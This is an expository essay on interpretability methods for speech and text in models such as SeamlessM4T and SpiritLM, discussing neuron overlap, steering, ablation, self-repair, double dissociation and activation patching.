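Speech and text can use the same neurons even when the lists of top neurons for each overlap little. Suppose 20,000 neurons in SeamlessM4T respond to German equally well in speech and text, and small random differences decide which 1,000 rank highest for each. The two lists would then share about 1,000² / 20,000 = 50 neurons, or 5%. Low overlap therefore need not conflict with the whole-layer comparison by Lee and colleagues, who found that after an early drop in similarity, speech and text become more similar over the encoder layers.

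High overlap also proves little by itself, because a neuron can respond to German in both speech and text without the decoder using that response. In the experiments on audio-language models, overlap poorly predicts whether steering works. Matching labels explain 92% of the variation for gender in DeSTA2.5-Audio, where steering failed for both labels, but only 25% for emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, where steering succeeded for all five labels.

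Successful steering shows directly that changing the neurons changes the output for an input type that wasn't used to find them. Overlap can't show this. However, some transfer follows from the architecture. SeamlessM4T's decoder has one set of weights, so setting a feed-forward neuron to a given value makes it contribute the same vector to the next calculation whether the input was speech or text. A change that pushes the output towards Chinese words for speech will therefore tend to do the same for text, even if the unsteered model uses quite different neurons to choose the output language for text.

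Ablation could distinguish these cases. If the model normally relies on the speech-derived control neurons for German text too, replacing their activations with values that carry no information about language should make it worse at repeating German, and doing the same to matched random neurons should do less harm. Lin and colleagues tried both steering and deactivation, and most tasks in their sweep declined before unrelated ones did, but they measured only recognition from audio for both methods. They point out that nobody has tested whether SeamlessM4T relies on its representation neurons at all.

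Those neurons are more interesting for comparing speech and text, because the model chooses an output language late, and that choice may have little to do with whether the input was spoken or written. A researcher could test them with written words that mean different things in two languages. For example, *chat* means an online conversation in German and a cat in French. The researcher could give SeamlessM4T the word as German text, with English as the output language, and set the representation neurons found with French speech to their French values. If the translation changed from "chat" to "cat", neurons found with speech would have changed how the model processes text.

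## What can recording and ablation show, and what can they not?

A neuron can carry information about modality that the model never uses. The model can also use a neuron that isn't necessary, because other neurons perform the same function. Even a necessary neuron may only pass on information that an earlier component computed. It therefore takes separate experiments to show that a neuron carries information about modality, that the model uses the neuron, that the neuron is necessary, and that it computes the information itself.

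| Claim | Experiment that bears on it | What the experiment leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron carries modality information | record its activations and check on new sentences that they separate speech from text | whether any later component responds to the difference |
| The model uses the information | shift the activation towards the other modality and look for a matching change in the output | whether the model could manage without it |
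| The model needs the neuron | ablate it and compare the damage with matched random neurons | whether the need has to do with modality |
| The computation happens there | compare what goes into a component with what comes out | whether other components do the same work |

### Carrying, using and needing

Within a single model, some of the first three claims can be true while others are false. In multilingual BERT, Antverg and Belinkov could usually set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero without causing any extra errors. They also tried shifting neurons from their average activation for one grammatical class towards their average for another. For the 50 neurons in layer 2 that differed most between masculine and feminine Spanish words, zeroing made the model wrong on 1% of words and shifting made it wrong on 49%. After shifting, the model produced the right word in the wrong gender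 in 37% of all cases.

Shifting the neurons was a much larger intervention than zeroing them. For the top-ranked neurons, the shift was about eight times the difference between the two averages, which would push them far outside their normal range. But an arbitrary shift of that size would rarely produce the same word with a different gender, so the result is good evidence that the model uses these neurons for gender, even though it can do without them. No words were masked, so the model probably had plenty of other information to use when the neurons were zeroed.

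The best ranking for finding neurons that carry information may not be the best for finding neurons that have an effect when changed. Antverg and Belinkov found that shifting neurons had more effect when they ranked them by the difference between class averages than when they used the Gaussian ranking, although the Gaussian ranking gave the best predictions from small sets of neurons. Average precision, like the Gaussian ranking, measures how well neurons carry information.

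For the second claim, the output has to change in the right way. In the latest revision of their paper, Nakai and colleagues labelled 100 outputs by hand, most from steering SeamlessM4T v2 between German and Chinese. With control neurons from step 11, about 84% of the tokens in the steered speech recognition transcripts were in the target language and fitted the intended meaning. But half of the transcripts collapsed into repetition, compared with a tenth when they overwrote random neurons. On the text repetition task, a fifth of the outputs collapsed this way. These percentages seem to rest on only ten outputs per condition, but they suggest that steering also does some general damage, and more in speech recognition than in text repetition.

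The fourth claim is the hardest to establish, because a neuron that only passes information on can meet the first three tests. Cross-attention keys and values, for example, are linear projections of the encoder's output, so any difference between speech and text that a linear classifier can find in them was already in that output. Overwriting them might ruin the translation, but that would only show that the information passes through them.

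To show that a component computes something, a researcher has to find information in its output that was missing from its input or less usable there. The speech encoder would be a good place to try this because its language-selective neurons are concentrated in layers 4 to 10. A researcher could train the same simple classifier on the input and the output of each component in those layers to see which components make the language easier to identify.

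### When ablating an important neuron does no harm

The simplest reason that ablating a relevant neuron may have no effect is redundancy. If a later neuron computes max(a, b), and *a* and *b* are both 1 for speech, then setting either one to 0 doesn't change the result, but setting both to 0 removes the signal. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so they were probably relevant, but ablating them one at a time could make each one look irrelevant.

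Later components can also react to the ablation itself, which is known as self-repair. Let *a* be what a neuron contributes to the correct next word, and let a later neuron contribute

b = max(0, 1 − a)

In a normal run, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the first neuron contributes the entire total of 1. If ablation sets *a* to 0, *b* rises to 1 and the total is still 1. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that the first neuron did nothing.

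Holding the later neurons at their values from the normal run reveals the compensation. In this example, *b* stays at 0 and the total falls to 0.

Layer normalisation can hide damage even without a backup neuron. If we ignore mean subtraction and some fixed scaling, it divides a vector by its length. The vector (6, 8) has a length of 10 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If one component supplied (3, 4) of that vector, deleting it leaves (3, 4), which has a length of 5 and also becomes (0.6, 0.8). The next component therefore receives the same input as before, even though half of the vector is gone. This example is extreme because the deleted part points in the same direction as the rest. When the directions differ, normalisation hides only some of the damage or changes its form.

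Ablating a neuron without harming the model's output is weak evidence that the model doesn't use that neuron. The evidence is stronger if the output also stays the same when a researcher holds later components fixed during the ablation, or shifts the neuron's activation towards the other class.

### One set for speech, another for text

Ablation can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making general damage look like damage to one modality. The usual safeguard is a double dissociation, an idea from neuropsychology. If one patient can read but not recognise faces, and another can recognise faces but not read, it is hard to argue that one of the two tasks is just more difficult. For speech and text, one set of neurons would have to harm mainly speech translation and another mainly text translation. Here are four invented sets:

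| Neurons overwritten | Loss in speech translation | Loss in text translation |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 60% | 10% |
| Set B | 10% | 60% |
| Set C | 20% | 60% |
| Set D | 50% | 90% |

Set C looks specific to text when considered alone, but the results for C and D could also be explained if text translation suffers more from any kind of damage and D does more damage than C. The total amount of damage can't explain the results for A and B, because A would have to do more damage than B to account for the speech results and less to account for the text results.

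The January experiment on SeamlessM4T v2 resembles C and D, because no set harmed speech while sparing text.

Even a double dissociation would not prove that one set of neurons is specific to speech and the other to text. Spoken inputs have many more positions than written ones, so set A might contain neurons that the decoder needs for any long input. Ablating each set and testing the model on long written passages would check this.

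Choosing the sets of neurons by selectivity is also a problem, because a text-selective key or value neuron can be a speech-selective one with its sign reversed. There is therefore little reason to expect the two kinds to have different functions. It would make more sense to choose one set by its estimated effect on speech translation and the other by its estimated effect on text translation.

### Necessary for one task or for all of them?

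Li and Subramani chose their circuits by estimated effect, in five text-only language models. They paired each question with a slightly altered version that has a different answer. One of their two methods then scores a neuron roughly as

(activation on altered question − activation on original) × average slope

The slope is how much the measure of the model's answer changes when the activation changes slightly, and it is averaged over points between the two versions of the question. A task's circuit contains the neurons that score in the top 10% for at least half of the task's questions. Another kind of circuit is built in the same way from attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks.

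For most circuits of either kind, ablation did more damage than ablating random sets, but only the neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, as the figures given earlier show.

The neuron result comes close to a double dissociation between many pairs of tasks, because accuracy on all but one task fell most when that task's own neurons were ablated. The exception was completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, where ablating the neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy at all. The result also falls short of a double dissociation because the comparison averages over the other five tasks, and because two of the six tasks come from the same science exam and have overlapping circuits.

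The larger components show how damage to a shared pathway can be mistaken for specialisation. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 whole feed-forward blocks and three attention heads, one of which attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text. Someone who studied a single task would find these components in its circuit, see performance collapse when they were removed, and might take them for the mechanism behind that task.

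Even when Li and Subramani ablated only the components that one task's circuit had and another's lacked, accuracy usually fell about as much on other tasks as on the first task. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

Speech and text inputs share cross-attention in SeamlessM4T v2, but a failure there could look specific to text. A word usually covers more positions in speech than in text. If damage made attention slightly less precise, the decoder might still attend to the right word in speech but to a neighbouring word in text. Text translation would then fail first, as it did in the January experiment, even if the damaged neurons were equally important for both inputs. This explanation is a guess, but comparing the attention weights before and after ablation would test it.

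The neuron circuits leave out most of the neurons that matter for a particular question. For a typical question, only about 4% of the highest-scoring neurons belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% of the larger components. Most of the neurons that matter for one question do not matter for most others. A set of 1,000 neurons chosen from averages over many sentences may likewise leave out most of what the decoder relies on for a particular sentence.

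The choice of method also strongly affects which components are in a circuit. Li and Subramani's two methods gave component circuits for the same task with a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while circuits for two different tasks found with one of the methods overlapped by 0.56. For neurons, the overlap between methods was 0.16.

### Are single dimensions the right units?

Ranking neurons one by one assumes that each dimension means something on its own. Attention doesn't require this of its keys. Within one attention head, take any invertible matrix *M*, multiply every query *q* by *M*, and multiply every key *k* by the inverse transpose of *M*. Every score stays the same:

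(Mq) · (M⁻ᵀk) = qᵀ Mᵀ M⁻ᵀ k = q · k

The matrices can be built into the weights that produce the queries and keys. The rewritten model then gives the same output as the original for every input, but its key neurons have different activations.

Two dimensions are enough to see the consequences. This rewriting adds the second key dimension to the first, and subtracts the first query dimension from the second:

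(k₁, k₂) → (k₁ + k₂, k₂) and (q₁, q₂) → (q₁, q₂ − q₁)

The new score is q₁(k₁ + k₂) + (q₂ − q₁)k₂, which simplifies to q₁k₁ + q₂k₂, the old score. The table applies this change to the average keys of four inputs, with the query (2, 1), which becomes (2, −1). The scores are not divided by √d.

| Input | Original key | Score | Rewritten key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech 1 | (1, 3) | 5 | (4, 3) | 5 |
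| Speech 2 | (1, −3) | −1 | (−2, −3) | −1 |
| Text 1 | (−1, 2) | 0 | (1, 2) | 0 |
| Text 2 | (−1, −2) | −4 | (−3, −2) | −4 |

In the original model, the first key dimension is 1 for speech and −1 for text, so its average precision for speech is 1. In the rewritten model, ranking the inputs by this dimension gives speech, text, speech, text, so its average precision is 0.83. The second dimension scores 0.75 in both models. The rewritten model behaves identically to the original, but it no longer has the neuron that perfectly separated speech from text.

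The effect of an ablation also depends on the choice of dimensions. Suppose the keys at two positions in a sentence are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The scores are 5 and −1, so the head attends mostly to the first position. Setting the first key dimension to zero in the original model gives scores of 3 and −3. The gap is still 6, so the attention weights don't change. In the rewritten model, the same ablation gives scores of −3 and 3, so the head now attends mostly to the second position.

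The same argument applies to values and the output projection. If o₁ and o₂ are the vectors by which the projection multiplies the two value dimensions, then

o₁v₁ + o₂v₂ = o₁(v₁ + v₂) + (o₂ − o₁)v₂

so a model can store v₁ + v₂ in place of v₁ and correct for it in the projection.

This freedom only extends to mixing dimensions within one head. Qwen2-Audio also rotates pairs of query and key dimensions by an angle that depends on the position, which leaves less room for rewriting its keys but doesn't affect its values. Training may also favour some dimensions over others, because common training algorithms adjust the step size for each weight separately. Still, the way attention works doesn't give any single key or value dimension a meaning of its own.

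The concentration of modality-selective neurons in cross-attention is therefore better evidence about whole heads than about particular dimensions. Whether a classifier can distinguish speech from text using all of a head's key dimensions doesn't depend on how the model stores them, and neither does the damage from removing the whole head. Another option is to learn more meaningful units. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes doing this for GPT-2 by training separate networks that represent each token's queries and keys with about 10 to 20 active features.

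### Feed-forward neurons and the current debate

Feed-forward neurons are different because the model sets negative numbers to zero in each dimension separately. If two inner dimensions are 1 and −1, they become 1 and 0. Adding the second dimension to the first beforehand would give 0 and −1, which would become 0 and 0, and no later matrix could restore the lost 1. Apart from special cases, researchers can only reorder these neurons or multiply them by positive numbers without changing the output.

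Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each feed-forward neuron also has a fixed vector, which is multiplied by the neuron's activation and added to the running total that later layers take as input. A feed-forward neuron is therefore a real unit of the calculation, though it may still mix unrelated meanings.

For years, many researchers thought that most neurons mixed meanings. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the classic evidence for this, which came largely from an early image model with architectural problems. Hardly any neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after later improvements to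 the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata presents the broader claim, that most neurons are understandable even in very large models, as a working hypothesis.

Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion by looking at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's calculation. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word *John* both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at its inputs would see a mixture of computer security and the Bible.

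That example matters for speech and text because average precision depends only on when a neuron fires. A feed-forward neuron could rank near the top for speech and still add something unrelated to sound, such as extra weight on a common English word. Listing the words that its fixed output vector makes more likely would be a quick check.

Other recent work supports using neurons, but findings differ on how simple they make a model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to separate mixed meanings. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani's feature circuits were about as task-specific as their neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent between questions.

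*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested sparsity in one model by keeping only the strongest 8% of feed-forward neurons on each token, while leaving one part of the model untouched. Prediction error rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then measured how many neurons 23 models needed to keep the rise in error within that limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold, so the larger models have more neurons to examine.

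This debate is about feed-forward neurons in text and image models, so it doesn't change the argument about cross-attention keys and values.

### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those recorded in another. Ablation removes information, whereas patching supplies different information, so copying a set of neurons' activations from a successful run into a failing one can test whether those neurons are sufficient to change the output. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether they are necessary.

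*Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (Maghsoudi and Mishra, 2026) used both directions on a network that reconstructs speech from electrodes in the brain. The recordings come from one participant, who spoke sentences aloud, mimed them silently and imagined saying them. The paper compares these ways of speaking, but the same method can be used to compare speech and text.

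Maghsoudi and Mishra first replaced the activations of a whole layer. When they used activations from spoken sentences in the reconstruction of imagined sentences, the result reached a correlation of 0.954 with the target sound. When they used activations from imagined sentences in the reconstruction of spoken ones, the correlation was only 0.177. They conclude that the difference between the modes comes from the network's internal representations, not from the quality of the brain signals.

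That conclusion doesn't follow. In this network, everything after the replaced layer depends only on that layer, so replacing all of it is the same as feeding in the other recording. The patched score for imagined input should therefore equal the network's normal score for spoken input. The same should be true of mimed input, which also reached exactly 0.954. The paper gives normal scores of 0.752 for spoken and 0.725 for imagined sentences, so those must come from a different training or scoring set-up.

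The partial patches are more informative. The first layer has 64 channels, which Maghsoudi and Mishra replaced 16 at a time.

| Channels replaced | Spoken into imagined | Imagined into spoken |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 0.576 | 0.940 |
| Second 16 | 0.535 | 0.935 |
| Third 16 | 0.659 | 0.932 |
| Last 16 | 0.503 | 0.934 |

If imagined input normally scores 0.177 in this set-up, any quarter of the channels was enough for a large improvement, and the third quarter helped most. But the network did not need any particular quarter, since replacing one for spoken input barely lowered the score from 0.954. Together, these results show redundancy. Ablation alone would not have tested whether one quarter was enough to improve the score.

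A stricter test kept the third group of channels from the matching spoken sentence and filled the rest from a different spoken sentence. The correlation for imagined input was 0.666, compared with 0.564 when a random block of 16 channels was kept instead. In the test for necessity, the chosen and random blocks both scored 0.575, so the chosen channels did better than random ones only in the test for sufficiency.

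No single neuron had a large effect, and the most helpful neuron varied from sentence to sentence. Across 200 sentences, between 69 and 129 different neurons ranked as most helpful at least once, depending on the layer and the pair of modes. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits were similarly inconsistent from one question to the next.

### Recalling facts from speech

Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, studied speech and text directly, in SpiritLM. This model extends the text model Llama 2 with tokens that stand for short stretches of sound, so one decoder reads both. They gave it unfinished statements such as "The capital of Italy is", in writing or in a synthetic voice, and ran each one three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject, here "Italy". In the third, they kept the noise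 but restored one component's activation from the first run. The component's indirect effect is

P(correct answer, restored) − P(correct answer, noisy)

For written statements, the results were almost the same as in Llama 2 itself. Restoring activations helped most around the subject in the earlier layers and at the last token in the later ones. For spoken statements, the effects were much smaller and more spread out, although some remained around the subject. Modica and colleagues conclude that the mechanism for recalling facts carries over only partly to speech, but they do not establish why.

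Two features of the measurement could contribute to the gap. First, the indirect effect usually can't exceed the probability lost to the noise. Suppose noise lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.60 to 0.05 for text and from 0.15 to 0.05 for speech. A component that restores 60% of the loss has an indirect effect of 0.33 for text and 0.06 for speech, even though it is equally important in both. Modica and colleagues kept only statements that the model could complete, but the probability of the right answer could still be high or low. Dividing each effect by the total loss would remove this difference.

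Speech and text also differ in the number of positions a name takes up. If a name takes two text tokens but twenty speech tokens, restoring one position recovers half of the name in text but only a twentieth of it in speech. Restoring all of a name's positions together would make the comparison fairer.

This experiment also copies activations only between inputs of the same modality, text or speech. It compares where the model recalls facts in each modality, but it can't show whether the model could use an activation from text while processing speech. Testing that would require adding noise to the spoken "Italy", inserting the activations from the written "Italy", and checking whether the model again answers "Rome".

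In SeamlessM4T v2, the counterfactual ablation described earlier would copy decoder activations from a run on the written form of a sentence into a run on the spoken form, so that mainly the modality changes. If the translation stays good, the decoder doesn't need those neurons to have their speech values. If it gets worse, either the decoder relies on those values or mixing activations from two runs has disrupted it. Copying the same neurons' activations from a second recording of the sentence would show how much damage the mixing does by itself.

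Using two different sentences would test whether the neurons carry meaning in a form that speech and text share. An experimenter could give the model the spoken sentence *Der Hund schläft* ("The dog is sleeping") and replace some of the decoder's activations with those from a run on the written sentence *Die Katze schläft* ("The cat is sleeping"). If the model wrote "cat", the copied neurons would be enough to override the speech input. The copied set would have to be small, because copying the decoder's whole vector after the last layer would always produce the text run's next word, for the same reason that the full patch worked in the brain-to-speech network.
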